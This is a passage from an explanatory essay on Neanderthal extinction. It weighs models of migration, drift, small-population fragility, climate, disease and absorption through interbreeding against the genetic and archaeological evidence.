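To compare their model with the archaeological record, Kolodny and Feldman simulated between 10 and 500 European bands, with 500 runs for each number. In each run, they measured how long both populations held a visible share, from the last time newcomers had 10 per cent of the territories to the last time they reached 90 per cent. They rejected the model if only one run in 20 was as short as the real coexistence, which they put at 12,000 years.

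For 5,000 people living in bands of 50, or 50,000 in groups of 500, they would reject it only if territories changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. For comparison, they cite studies of traditional societies in which 2 to 30 per cent of groups were replaced each generation, which means a given group was replaced about once every 80 to 1,250 years. But those groups were mostly settled farmers and numbered hundreds or thousands of people, so they are a loose guide to Ice Age hunters.

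The test is also lenient, because a model passes even if it reproduces the real speed of replacement only in its luckiest runs. The 12,000-year figure is about twice the overlap that recent fossil finds indicate for Europe, excluding the disputed tooth from Grotte Mandrin. With an overlap of 5,000 years, a model would pass the same test only if territories changed hands at least every 200 years or so.

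Another problem is that this version lets any band in Europe replace any other, however far away. Kolodny and Feldman therefore ran a spatial version in which only a neighbouring band can fill a gap. They divided Europe's bands among ten separate lines, along which newcomers could advance. The table shows how many times each territory changed hands in a typical (median) run, and the average time between changes that this implies for two lengths of overlap.

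| Bands in Europe | Changes of hands per territory | Interval, if replacement took 12,000 years | Interval, if it took 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 430 years | 180 years |
| 200 | 110 | 110 years | 45 years |
| 300 | 250 | 48 years | 20 years |
| 400 | 442 | 27 years | 11 years |
| 500 | 694 | 17 years | 7 years |

With 100 bands, chance could plausibly explain the replacement. With 400 or 500, replacement in a typical run is quick enough only if territories change hands about once a generation or more often, which is hard to reconcile with bands that raised children. Individual runs vary widely, so quick replacement is still possible with many bands, but unlikely.

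Geography also explains much of the disagreement with Shultz and colleagues, who found that replacement by chance would take far too long. They put 100 bands in a single line, while Kolodny and Feldman arranged 100 bands in ten lines of ten. The time a randomly moving frontier takes to cross a line is proportional to the square of the line's length. In the single line, each territory changes hands about 2,500 times, roughly 90 times as often as in the short lines. Kolodny and Feldman admit that their choice of ten lines was somewhat arbitrary, and archaeologists don't know how many independent routes newcomers took.

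Chance can decide the outcome even when fitness is slightly unequal. As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when population size times the fitness gap is about one or less. That allows a gap of 0.01 per cent among 10,000 people, or one per cent in a local population of 100. Kolodny and Feldman think the first encounters involved few enough people that gaps of up to 0.1 or even one per cent would have had little effect. For competition to replace the Neanderthals in time, the gap would have to be four or five per cent, well above that range.

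### What the neutral model assumes

Shultz and colleagues suspect that one-way migration is an unacknowledged fitness advantage, because it is unclear why only one of two equally capable populations would keep moving into the other's land. They say much the same about a larger starting population, since populations usually become large by reproducing successfully. In neutral simulations without one-way migration, Neanderthals make long and deep incursions into the newcomers' territory. Yet nobody has found Neanderthal fossils or tools in Africa, although the route was open, since *Homo sapiens* had moved from Eurasia back into the Horn of Africa by about 30,000 years ago.

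That absence counts against a neutral model in which the frontier can move freely in both directions. It does not rule out a neutral model with a much larger African population, because a few bands entering an already full continent would rarely have left a trace. Shultz and colleagues also argue that people in sub-Saharan Africa have no Neanderthal DNA. Geneticists have since found some there, though *Homo sapiens* returning to Africa could have carried it. The model cannot determine whether Africa's larger population itself reflected a fitness advantage or more habitable land.

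Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, raise a different objection to Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model, which gives neither population an advantage but still assumes that both competed for the same habitat. In the model, either population can occupy any vacant territory, and a territory occupied by newcomers is no longer available to Neanderthals. If Neanderthals had lived mainly in woodland and newcomers in open country, a vacant woodland territory would normally have gone to another Neanderthal band, and further arrivals on the plains would have made little difference. Like competitive exclusion, the neutral model therefore depends on both populations seeking the same habitat.

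### Simulating a population that is too small

Vaesen and colleagues left *Homo sapiens* out altogether and asked whether a small Neanderthal population could have died out by itself. They considered three dangers that conservation biologists study in endangered animals:

- Inbreeding: when relatives have children together, a child is more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents.
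- Allee effects: population growth falls at low density, for instance because mates are hard to find or there are too few people to hunt together and help with children.
- Random fluctuation: a run of deaths, or a generation with too few girls, can finish off a small group that would have been safe at a larger size.

They gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers to avoid assuming that Neanderthals were inferior. Without inbreeding or Allee effects, the population grew by about 0.8 per cent a year, fast enough to double in under 90 years. They then simulated starting populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people, running each simulation ten times for 10,000 years. They classed a population as at risk if at least one of the ten runs ended in extinction, and as certain to die out if all ten did.

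Inbreeding alone had little effect. Vaesen and colleagues measured its harm in "lethal equivalents", roughly the number of hidden gene variants that would kill a child who inherited them from both parents. Estimates for living people run from 0.58 to 2.2, or up to 3.2 if they include deaths before birth. Within that range, only populations that started with 50 people were at risk. Even if all Neanderthals had lived in 100 isolated bands of 50, inbreeding would have had to destroy every band, with odds of roughly ten to one against that happening in each case.

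This result depends on Neanderthals having carried no more harmful variants than people do today, which genomes can help to test. It also applies only to populations that started small and could grow to 5,000. A band that stayed at 50 for centuries would have been worse off. Some Neanderthals were certainly inbred. Ríos, Kivell and colleagues (2019), in *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)*, found 17 congenital anomalies in the bones of 13 related individuals. At least four had a gap in the topmost neck vertebra, which is uncommon today. The gap usually causes no symptoms in living people, so it is better evidence that relatives had children together than that the children died as a result.

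Allee effects were much more dangerous. Vaesen and colleagues gave the share of women who have a child in a given year as

E = p × N/(N + A)

where p is the share when the population is large, N is the number of people and A is the strength of the Allee effect. They set p at 0.33, which corresponds to one birth every three years. In a population of 1,000, extinction became possible when A reached 200 and certain when it reached 301. At those values the average interval between births is only 3.6 and four years, and among recent hunter-gatherers it ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years. As numbers fall, the effect strengthens. With A still at 301, the interval is nearly five years in a population of 500 and about 12 years in a population of 100.

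Nobody has measured A for humans, so these figures show only how strong the effect would have to be. The case is also much stronger for small populations than for large ones. Vaesen and colleagues calculate that even 70,000 people would die out if the interval rose to 3.84 years, but for a population that size the formula gives that interval only if A is around 19,000. The value of A that would drive a population of 1,000 extinct would reduce births among 70,000 people by less than 0.5 per cent. For the effect to threaten a population that large, mates or helpers would have to be scarce while tens of thousands of people were still alive. That is possible if they were thinly spread, but it is a strong assumption.

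Combining inbreeding with Allee effects changed the results less than we might expect. With inbreeding at the top of the modern range, somewhat weaker Allee effects endangered populations of 50 and 100, but adding inbreeding made no difference at 500. All of these simulations include random fluctuation, which determines which populations survive when the Allee effect is strong enough to endanger them but too weak to make extinction certain. Vaesen and colleagues conclude that Allee effects probably drove the decline, while inbreeding occasionally finished off a local group.

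### Why they had not died out earlier

Genetic studies that Vaesen and colleagues cite put the Neanderthals' effective population size at only 3,000 to 3,900 from about 400,000 years ago until shortly before their extinction. Vaesen and colleagues argue that a small population can persist for thousands of years and then die out through bad luck, which would explain how the Neanderthals survived for so long despite the danger of small numbers. A poor year for births may coincide with good hunting, and one group may grow while another shrinks. Everything goes wrong everywhere at once only very rarely, but it will happen given enough time.

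The answer works only if the risk of extinction was very low for most of that time. A population with a ten per cent chance of dying out in each 10,000 years has only about a two per cent chance of lasting for 360,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk must be below two per cent per 10,000 years, and a risk that low makes luck alone a poor explanation of why the Neanderthals died out just after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Mountain gorillas have also survived for thousands of generations in very small numbers. Small populations die out more easily, but something else probably determined when the Neanderthals did.

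Vaesen and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* groups could have contributed to the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups, which would have made it harder for Neanderthals to reach one another and find mates. One connected population would have become several isolated ones, each more exposed to inbreeding, Allee effects and bad luck. The newcomers would not have needed to hunt better than Neanderthals or eat the same food.

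### Small falls in fertility

A population can also be fragile because its births barely cover its deaths. Degioanni and colleagues simulated a Neanderthal population that was stable on average, then lowered the fertility of women aged 18 to 20, who were having their first children and made up about ten per cent of the female population. They chose cuts that would bring the population down in roughly 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 years.

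| Fall in young women's fertility | Chance of falling below 5,000 | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | not given |
| 2.7% | 53% | 11,200 years |
| About 5% | 75% | 7,100 years |
| 8% | 93% | 4,800 years |

Infant deaths mattered even more. Lowering first-year survival by 0.4 per cent was enough to make the population collapse in 10,000 years. The eastern group, the smallest of the three in the model, usually collapsed first, since young people tended to leave it for the west and south. Migration between the groups helped the population as a whole because it added people to the groups closest to extinction.

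These cuts in fertility are tiny, but two features of the model increase their effect. First, its extinction threshold is 5,000 people, which is the size of the entire Neanderthal population in some published estimates. Second, the lower fertility lasts for thousands of years, however few people remain. If food shortage caused it, as Degioanni and colleagues suggest, a smaller population might have had more food per person and recovered. The decline would continue only if the food supply shrank along with the population, or if newcomers ate the food that the missing Neanderthals would have eaten.

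### Climate shocks and introduced disease

A cold phase could endanger a small Neanderthal population even if Europe stayed habitable. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed stable or grew while their numbers fell. One possible reason is that groups in worsening regions, such as parts of Iberia, could not reach better land in central Europe or exchange members with other groups.

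Neanderthal populations had shrunk and recovered before. Fotiadou and colleagues infer from maternal DNA that late Neanderthals across Europe descended largely from a population that began to diversify in southwestern France about 65,000 years ago and later spread out again. The recovery left them genetically very similar to one another. So a climatic shock could do lasting damage even when numbers recovered, by leaving the population less genetically varied when the next shock came.

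*Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated how Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* populations moved and grew in Iberia as the climate changed. In the simulation, Neanderthals lived mainly in coastal refuges and were already declining when *Homo sapiens* arrived. Their end was probably hastened by Heinrich Event 5, an earlier cold phase in which icebergs poured into the North Atlantic and much of Iberia became colder and drier. The simulation estimates where people could live partly from the locations of known archaeological sites, so it does not independently confirm the coastal refuges. But it shows how climate could weaken a population before newcomers reached it.

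Disease would have worked differently, because it depends on contact. In *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone*, Greenbaum, Getz and colleagues (2019) ask why *Homo sapiens* replaced the Neanderthals elsewhere only tens of thousands of years after the two populations met in the Levant, and why the replacement then took only a few thousand years. They propose that each population carried pathogens that it tolerated and the other did not. Bands that crossed into the other's territory would have fallen ill, so neither population could advance. Occasional interbreeding would have passed on genes for resistance, slowly weakening the barrier.

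The disease barrier may not have weakened equally for both populations. Tropical regions have more human pathogens, so Neanderthals may have faced more new diseases than *Homo sapiens* did. In one run, Greenbaum and colleagues exposed one population to 60 new pathogens and the other to 100. The population exposed to 60 kept up more contact, acquired resistance genes faster and overcame its disease burden first, while the other was still vulnerable to about 75 pathogens. The first population could then expand, carrying diseases into regions where nobody had any resistance. In a version of the model that replaced changes in behaviour with changes in population density, the less burdened population again recovered first, but its lead did not always grow.

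The numbers in these runs are illustrative. Degioanni and colleagues found that large increases in mortality wiped out the population much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Neanderthal groups also lived so far apart that an epidemic might have killed one group without reaching the next. Repeated local losses to disease are therefore a more convincing explanation than a single plague across the continent.

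### Whether demography is a separate cause

Some philosophers of biology object to treating "demography" as an alternative to competition and climate. An extinction is a fall in population to zero, so citing a falling population only restates what needs explaining. The reasons a population is small or shrinking usually involve its environment or its ability to compete. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the favoured newcomers come from a continent with room for more bands, which is a fact about the environment. In the model by Degioanni and colleagues, fertility falls, and fertility is a component of fitness. Vaesen and colleagues start with small Neanderthal groups, but the groups may have been small because of harsh climates or the way Neanderthals lived.

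The philosophers compare this to the Black Death. The growth of towns helped the plague spread through medieval Europe by crowding people together, so town growth and crowding were not separate causes. Similarly, if climate and competition affected the Neanderthals partly through demography, we cannot add up separate shares of blame for the three.

They also object to confusing demography with neutrality. A model can follow only births, deaths and migration and still describe a population that is losing a competition, so leaving fitness out of the equations does not show that fitness was equal. Kolodny and Feldman, and Vaesen and colleagues, call their models null hypotheses and argue that we should prefer them because they are simpler. But a null hypothesis in an experiment represents the background noise that a real effect has to exceed, whereas a neutral account of the Neanderthals is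 a rival explanation of what happened. It needs evidence like any other explanation, and an account based only on competition or only on climate would be just as simple.

This seems right as a point about explaining one actual extinction. Luck could still have played some part, since a run of unlucky births need not reflect the environment or competition. The models' conditional results also still hold. Whatever made Africa's population larger, a steady flow of migrants from it could have replaced the Neanderthals without any newcomer being better at surviving in Europe. Neanderthal groups were also easier to destroy because they were small, regardless of what had made them so.

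### What each mechanism needs

Swamping by migration and chance has four conditions:

1. Newcomers keep arriving or multiplying from a source that residents cannot take over. The flow can be slow, but it has to last. If it stops early, the newcomers' chance of complete replacement drops back to whatever share they hold at that moment.
2. Newcomers can occupy the places that residents vacate. A separate habitat that newcomers cannot use protects the residents from swamping, just as it protects them from competitive exclusion.
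3. Residents have no comparable reserve from which to replace their own losses. When migration runs both ways, the larger source has the advantage.
4. Places change hands often enough. Certain replacement in the long run may still take hundreds of thousands of years if there are many territories and turnover is slow.

Fragility has different ones:

1. Residents are few, or live in groups so isolated that each is effectively a small population. For inbreeding to matter much, the simulations suggest groups of about 100 people or fewer.
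2. Losses make life harder for the survivors. If having fewer people instead means more food for each of them, and they can still find mates and helpers, numbers may recover.
3. Other groups cannot come to the rescue. Even modest movement between groups can refill one that is failing.
4. Something raises the risk above the level that the population has already survived. For Neanderthals this could have been a cold phase, a new disease or newcomers who cut groups off from one another. Pure bad luck would also do, but it leaves the timing unexplained.

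## Absorption through interbreeding

In Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model, newcomers take over only as Neanderthal bands die out. In absorption, the Neanderthals' descendants join the newcomers' population, so no band has to die out and Neanderthals may have as many grandchildren as newcomers do.

Interbreeding can also happen without absorption, and residents can dwindle without interbreeding. Suppose that 100 Neanderthals share a region with 900 newcomers:

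- Swamping without mixing: the newcomers multiply to 9,900 and the Neanderthals stay at 100. The Neanderthals' share drops from ten per cent to one, but they are still a separate people.
- Absorption: everyone chooses partners regardless of origin. After several generations, each person has about ten per cent Neanderthal ancestry and nobody has only Neanderthal ancestors.
- Extinction with a few mixed descendants: two Neanderthals have children with newcomers and the other 98 leave no descendants. Later generations have about 0.2 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, and something other than interbreeding has to explain what happened to the 98.

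### From the assimilation model to the Neanderthal genome

*Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* (2021) reviews the debate between two opposed accounts of modern human origins in the 1980s and 1990s. In the multiregional model, populations across Africa and Eurasia evolved together for more than a million years, linked by interbreeding. In the recent African origin model, *Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa, spread 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and replaced everyone else. Fred Smith and Erik Trinkaus each proposed an intermediate assimilation model, in which modern humans came mainly from Africa but interbred widely with the people they met. Günter Bräuer's "hybridization and replacement" model also combined an African origin with some interbreeding.

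The early evidence for mixing came from bones. Some late Neanderthals, such as those from Vindija in Croatia and Saint-Césaire in France, have modern-looking features, and some early *Homo sapiens* in Europe have features that look Neanderthal. Villa and Roebroeks note in *Neandertal demise* that researchers often dismissed these signs. As late as 2004, Currat and Excoffier published a paper titled *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion into Europe*. The debate changed in 2010, when geneticists published a draft Neanderthal genome from three Vindija bones and estimated that people outside Africa get one to four per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. The revised picture is often called "leaky replacement", a term used in *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* (2016).

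The genome confirmed that the two populations interbred, but the assimilation model also holds that interbreeding was a large part of how the Neanderthals disappeared. A small amount of Neanderthal DNA cannot establish that. In *Extremely Rare Interbreeding Events Can Explain Neanderthal DNA in Living Humans*, Neves and Serva (2012) argued that hardly any mixing was needed to produce it. Discover's *Neandertal introgression and admixture* describes a model in which 197 to 430 matings over 10,000 years would have been enough, or one every 23 to 50 years. So few could be enough because the newcomers' population grew as it spread, which multiplied any Neanderthal DNA it had picked up early on.

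It is also hard to tell from the DNA of living people whether mixing happened in a short burst or gradually over a long period. Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter (2021), in *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, found that the duration of mixing can be inferred only if the mixing was very recent.

### Dilution step by step

Amadei and colleagues asked how long slow immigration by *Homo sapiens* would take to replace a Neanderthal group's genes. For example, a group might have 30 breeding adults, all Neanderthals, on land that can support no more. Two *Homo sapiens* adults join and take the places of two residents, so 28/30 of the group's genes are still Neanderthal. Over the next couple of generations, the newcomers' genes spread through the group by interbreeding. Then two more newcomers arrive. The two residents they replace now have,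 on average, the same mix of genes as the rest of the group, so the Neanderthal share falls by the same proportion again, to (28/30)².

If newcomers replace a fraction x of the group in each cycle, the Neanderthal share of its genes after j cycles is

(1 − x)^j

Everyone has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. When partners pair up at random, the chance that both copies of a particular gene come from *Homo sapiens* is

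[1 − (1 − x)^j]²

People with two such copies are *sapiens* homozygotes for that gene. Amadei and colleagues treat replacement as nearly complete when they make up 99 per cent of the group, which happens after

j = ln(1 − √0.99) / ln(1 − x)

cycles. If x is 2/30, j is about 77. With one cycle a century, that takes 7,700 years.

| Cycles | Neanderthal share of genes | Both copies *sapiens* | One of each | Both copies Neanderthal |
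|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 40 | 6% | 88% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 77 | 0.5% | 99% | 1% | 0.002% |

The percentages apply to one gene at a time. At the end of the process, for any ten genes, about one person in ten still has a Neanderthal copy of at least one. Across thousands of genes, practically everyone has some Neanderthal DNA. If the arrivals stop, the shares stop changing. Amadei and colleagues suggest that this could explain the small amount of Neanderthal DNA in people today.

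According to the paper, x has to be between 0.008 and 0.08 for replacement to take 10,000 to 30,000 years. That range combines the results for arrivals every 50, 100 and 150 years. For arrivals once a century, the formula gives about 0.018 to 0.052, or roughly two to five newcomers per century for every 100 breeding adults. This is an average over all Neanderthal groups, so some could receive several newcomers while others received none.

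The required inflow of newcomers is larger if the available time was shorter. Amadei and colleagues base their range on what they take to be the usual estimate of coexistence in Europe, at least 10,000 to 15,000 years, plus earlier contact in the Levant. Recent fossil finds suggest 5,000 to 6,000 years for Europe, in which case newcomers would have to replace 8 to 10 per cent of every group each century. In France and northern Spain, where the estimated overlap is 1,400 to 2,900 years, the figure rises to between 17 and 32 per cent.

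### How far the result is built in

The Neanderthal share tends to zero for any x above zero, because nothing in the model pushes it back up. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for gene shares is the same as that of the continent–island model, a standard tool of population genetics in which a large population keeps sending migrants to a small one. The value of x determines only how fast the share falls, and nobody has measured it. The range of 0.008 to 0.08 comes from choosing how long replacement should take and solving for x. The model shows that slow migration could have diluted the Neanderthals' genes, but it is not evidence that this happened.

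The Neanderthals' share falls because newcomers take a fraction x of the places in each cycle. It would still average (1 − x)^j if newcomers joined the group but had children only with one another. Interbreeding changes how the genes are distributed among people. After ten cycles, nearly everyone would be mixed, whereas without interbreeding half the group would be Neanderthals and half *Homo sapiens*. The model therefore describes both swamping and absorption, but swamping causes the dilution. The rate of dilution depends on newcomers always finding a place and residents always making way. If the group turned away half of its would-be members, x would halve and the same dilution would take roughly twice as long.

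The endless source matters because it means that mixing never changes the *Homo sapiens* in the model. Real populations are finite. If 5,000 Neanderthals and 50,000 *Homo sapiens* mixed completely, with neither at a disadvantage, they would form a single population with about nine per cent Neanderthal ancestry. The Neanderthals would have lost nearly all of their separate identity, but their genes would not dwindle any further.

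The most doubtful assumption is that genes flow only one way, into Neanderthal groups. Living people carry Neanderthal DNA, so genes also flowed the other way, and newcomers spreading into occupied land may take in a great deal of local DNA. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, simulated such an expansion on a square grid of 400 places, each able to support 20 locals or 40 newcomers. At the frontier, the few newcomers are surrounded by locals and often have children with them. Newcomers there also have the most room to grow, so their mixed families multiply fastest and supply the people who settle the next place. After 100 generations, more than half of the newcomers' ancestry was typically local. By the time they had filled the grid, only a small fraction of their original genes was left.

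Reich proposes that an expansion like this produced the Neanderthals between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago. In his hypothesis, a population related to modern humans spread into Europe with a new way of making stone tools, and kept the technique while local genes replaced about 95 per cent of its own. If the later expansion of *Homo sapiens* had gone the same way, Europeans would now be mostly Neanderthal by descent. They are not, so either the two populations seldom interbred at the frontier, or they did, but the mixed children mostly stayed with the Neanderthals or left few descendants among the newcomers. A one-way flow into Neanderthal groups would fit the second possibility, but Amadei and colleagues assume this flow without explaining it.

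### The Neanderthal from Vindija

If newcomers' genes had been accumulating in Neanderthal groups, late Neanderthals should have had more *sapiens* ancestry than earlier ones, but two sets of estimates show no such rise. Amadei and colleagues point out that a Neanderthal from Vindija, whom they date to about 40,000 years ago, had only about two per cent. A Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains in Siberia, who lived some 80,000 years earlier, had more. *Mapping gene flow between ancient hominins through demography-aware inference* (Hubisz, Williams and Siepel, 2020) gives nearly equal shares, 3.3 per cent for Vindija and 3.4 per cent for Altai.

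Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was uneven. Geography or culture could have kept some groups apart, and their model, which describes an average group, does not include such barriers. They argue that by 40,000 years ago most groups would have had mostly *sapiens* genes. Anyone from that time whom geneticists identify as a Neanderthal would therefore come from one of the rare isolated groups that had hardly mixed.

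The reply is right that geneticists would no longer classify a thoroughly mixed person as a Neanderthal. But luck cannot have kept a group unmixed for long at the rates the model needs. If each group had an even chance of receiving newcomers in any century, its chance of receiving none for 20 centuries would be about one in a million. Genetic drift could remove the newcomers' version of one gene, but it is very unlikely to have removed nearly all of their DNA while more kept arriving. The unmixed groups must have been behind lasting barriers, so interbreeding cannot explain why they disappeared too.

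How serious this problem is depends on how many such groups there were. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, reports that 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago show almost no sign of mating between close relatives, which suggests they belonged to a population larger than a tiny, isolated remnant.

### Selection against Neanderthal genes

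Amadei and colleagues assume no fitness gap between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. They argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because natural selection against Neanderthals would have made their genes disappear sooner. Studies of Neanderthal DNA in living people offer some support for such selection, but they mostly concern what happened to Neanderthal genes in *Homo sapiens* groups, while the model follows *sapiens* genes in Neanderthal groups.

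Harris and Nielsen (2016) simulated how harmful mutations built up in the small Neanderthal population. According to Genes to Genomes, a blog of the Genetics Society of America, they estimated that many mild mutations together made Neanderthals at least 40 per cent less fit than modern humans. Interbreeding brought these mutations into the much larger modern human population, where natural selection could remove them. In the simulations, Neanderthal ancestry started at about ten per cent and fell to the present two per cent, and most of the harmful variants disappeared within a few generations.

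If there were about ten *Homo sapiens* for every Neanderthal, completely random mixing would produce a starting share of Neanderthal DNA close to ten per cent. Today's two per cent could therefore result from a few hundred matings over 10,000 years, or from a complete merger after which selection removed most of the Neanderthal DNA. However, most of the DNA comes from a single period of mixing about 47,000 years ago. Even a complete merger then would have absorbed only the Neanderthals who lived where it happened, and others survived in Europe for thousands of years afterwards.

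The 40 per cent figure is hard to take literally as a difference in how many children people raised. By the replacement-time formula for competition, a gap that size would take newcomers from 1 to 99 per cent of a mixed population in 18 generations, or about 450 years. The figure adds up the simulated harm from many mutations, and depends on how much each one harms a person with a single copy. Rotival and Quintana-Murci (2020) explain in *Functional consequences of archaic introgression and their impact on fitness* that if harmful variants are mostly recessive, doing damage only in two copies, selection may even have favoured Neanderthal ancestry. A child of mixed parentage would usually have inherited a working copy from the other parent. Some Neanderthal variants also helped *Homo sapiens* directly, especially in fighting infections.

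In *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression*, Juric, Aeschbacher and Coop (2016) estimated how much selection would explain why Neanderthal DNA in living people is scarcer where genes are densely packed. The typical harmful variant reduced fitness by only about 0.04 per cent per generation, too little for selection to remove it reliably from the small Neanderthal population. But the first mixed generations would have inherited many such variants at once, and may have been much less fit as a result. Juric and colleagues estimated a starting share of 3.4 to 3.6 per cent Neanderthal ancestry, which they consider almost certainly too low because their method misses some of the early losses.

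Later work has narrowed down when selection acted against Neanderthal DNA. In *Limits of long-term selection against Neandertal introgression*, Petr, Pääbo and colleagues (2019) found no long-term loss of Neanderthal ancestry across the genome as a whole. Several earlier studies had reported a continuous decline over the past 55,000 years, which Petr and colleagues attributed to wrong assumptions about gene flow between African and non-African populations. They did find selection after the mixing, and it was strongest in DNA that controls how active genes are.

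Many researchers took the near-absence of Neanderthal DNA from the X chromosome as a sign that mixed children, especially sons, were often infertile. Platt and Tishkoff (2026), in *Cultural and social drivers of human genetic variation*, instead attribute it to who mated with whom. Women carry two X chromosomes and men one, so if most couples consisted of a Neanderthal man and a *Homo sapiens* woman, few Neanderthal X chromosomes would have entered the *sapiens* population. The same bias would have brought extra *sapiens* X chromosomes into Neanderthal groups, and Platt and Tishkoff report such an excess from an earlier period of mixing, about 250,000 years ago. The excess lies mainly outside the functional parts of the chromosome, which is evidence against selection as the cause. Reich finds the excess unconvincing because four other chromosomes have even higher estimates of *sapiens* ancestry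 than the X.

None of this shows that selection would always have sped up the dilution of Neanderthal groups. Ragsdale (2025), in *Archaic introgression and the distribution of shared variation under stabilizing selection*, considers traits for which a middling value is best. Two separated populations can reach the same ideal value through different combinations of gene variants. When they mix, the combinations break up and more people end up far from the ideal. For a variant with frequency p, the expected change per generation is roughly

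Δp ≈ (p − ½) × (a²/V) × p(1 − p)

where a is the variant's effect on the trait and V is larger when selection is weaker. The change is negative when p is below one half, so whichever version is rarer tends to be lost. In a Neanderthal group, the rarer version would at first be the newcomers'. Selection would then slow the dilution until *sapiens* variants were in the majority, and only after that speed it up.

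Selection of this kind would probably not have stopped the dilution. With newcomers replacing five per cent of a group each century, or a little over one per cent per generation, it could hold back a single variant only if a²/V were above about 0.2. One copy of such a variant would reduce an otherwise ideally suited person's fitness by about ten per cent, a very large effect for one gene. Poor survival or fertility among mixed children in general would be a bigger obstacle. If people of mixed parentage had half as many children as others, each newcomer would contribute about half as much to later generations, and dilution would take roughly twice as long to get going.

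### Whether the Neanderthals survived through their descendants

Some writers conclude from the dilution model that the Neanderthals never went extinct. Edwards writes in *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery* that "they became us". Amadei and colleagues themselves contrast genetic dilution with "a true extinction". An article in The Conversation observes that, with eight billion people alive, there has never been more Neanderthal DNA on Earth. One per cent of six billion people's DNA equals 60 million complete genomes, far more than the number of Neanderthals alive at any one time. But the same article says that the Neanderthals "lost their world". The historian Peter Sahlins, in Popular Archeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror*, writes that most of us are "a little bit Neanderthal" but also calls them our "long-extinct cousins".

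The two ways of speaking are compatible because a group's genes can survive after the group is gone, and its way of life can continue even if most of its genes are replaced. In Reich's hypothesis about Neanderthal origins, a technique for making tools outlasted most of the genes of the people who brought it. Dilution could have had a similar result. If two newcomers joined a group of 30 Neanderthals each century, they and their children might well have learned the group's language and hunting methods, and a recognisably Neanderthal community could have continued after its members had become almost entirely *sapiens* by descent. That is hard to reconcile with the archaeological record, in which the tool tradition that most archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals ends.

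The Conversation article suggests a different route, in which Neanderthals from groups of five to 15 people joined *Homo sapiens* bands of up to 150. Ten Neanderthals who joined a band of 150 would contribute about six per cent of its genes. They might live longer and raise more children than they would have on their own. But their group would end when they joined, and their grandchildren would probably grow up with the band's language and customs.

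It is reasonable to call absorption a form of survival. Every living population descends from earlier ones that no longer exist separately, and people seldom call all of those extinct. Absorption also need not harm anyone, whereas competitive exclusion works through early deaths and childlessness. The difference would matter a great deal to a Neanderthal who cared mainly about having descendants.

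But a population is more than its members' genes. Its members mostly have children with one another and, among humans, teach them a shared way of life. Once that stops, the population has ended, even if all of its members have descendants. Individual Neanderthals may therefore have living descendants even though the Neanderthals do not survive as a people. Conservationists have a similar worry that interbreeding with a common species can dilute a rare one out of existence, and Amadei and colleagues suggest applying their model to such cases. Likewise, if humans merged with AI, as some propose, some human traits might continue without any separate human community. How much the Neanderthals' loss mattered to those who went through it depends partly on whether they joined the newcomers willingly, which cannot be learned from DNA.

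### What the mechanism needs

Absorption has five conditions:

1. The two populations can have fertile children together. Some disadvantage for mixed children only slows the process, but a severe one can prevent it.
2. Mixed children grow up to have children within the newcomers' population, or within groups that are gradually becoming part of it. Most residents' family lines have to continue in this way. If only a few do, the residents have gone extinct and left some genes behind.
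3. Newcomers outnumber residents where the mixing happens, or keep arriving until they do. Otherwise the residents may absorb the newcomers, as the locals largely did in Reich's simulation.
4. Mixing reaches nearly every resident group. Any that stay apart behind geographical or cultural barriers remain a separate population, and their disappearance needs another explanation.
5. The mixing continues for long enough. At two to five newcomers a century for every 100 breeding adults, almost complete genetic replacement takes 10,000 to 30,000 years, though a small group that moves in with a larger one can lose its separate identity within a generation or two.

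## How far the evidence separates the accounts

Every account ends with no Neanderthals in Europe, so their disappearance alone cannot show which one is right. The accounts differ more in what they predict for the period before the disappearance. The table lists what we should find if each account described the main cause.

| Main cause | Dates | Genomes | Archaeology | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
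| Competition | Neanderthals disappear within a few thousand years of contact | No decline before contact | Both populations hunt the same prey | Neanderthals last longest where newcomers cannot live |
| Migration and chance | Length of overlap varies widely | Some newcomer groups leave no descendants | No difference in skill | The frontier moves both ways |
| Small-population decline | Decline can begin before contact | Inbreeding, or a build-up of harmful variants | Sites become few and scattered | Isolated groups go first |
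| Climate | Losses follow cold phases | Sudden falls in effective population size | Prey becomes scarce | The worst-hit regions empty first |
| Disease | Losses follow contact | Sudden falls in effective population size | Little trace | Losses spread from the zone of contact |
| Absorption | Long overlap, unless newcomers arrive in large numbers | Late Neanderthals have growing *sapiens* ancestry | Mixed communities | Only isolated groups stay unmixed |

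### Dates near the limit of radiocarbon

To learn whether Neanderthals in a region disappeared before or after newcomers arrived, archaeologists often need dates accurate to within a few centuries. That accuracy is hard to achieve with radiocarbon dating for bones around 40,000 years old. The amount of radiocarbon in a bone halves about every 5,700 years, so only about one per cent is left by then. If modern carbon from glue or soil makes up one per cent of the carbon in a sample, the amount of radiocarbon roughly doubles, and the bone looks more than 5,000 years too young.

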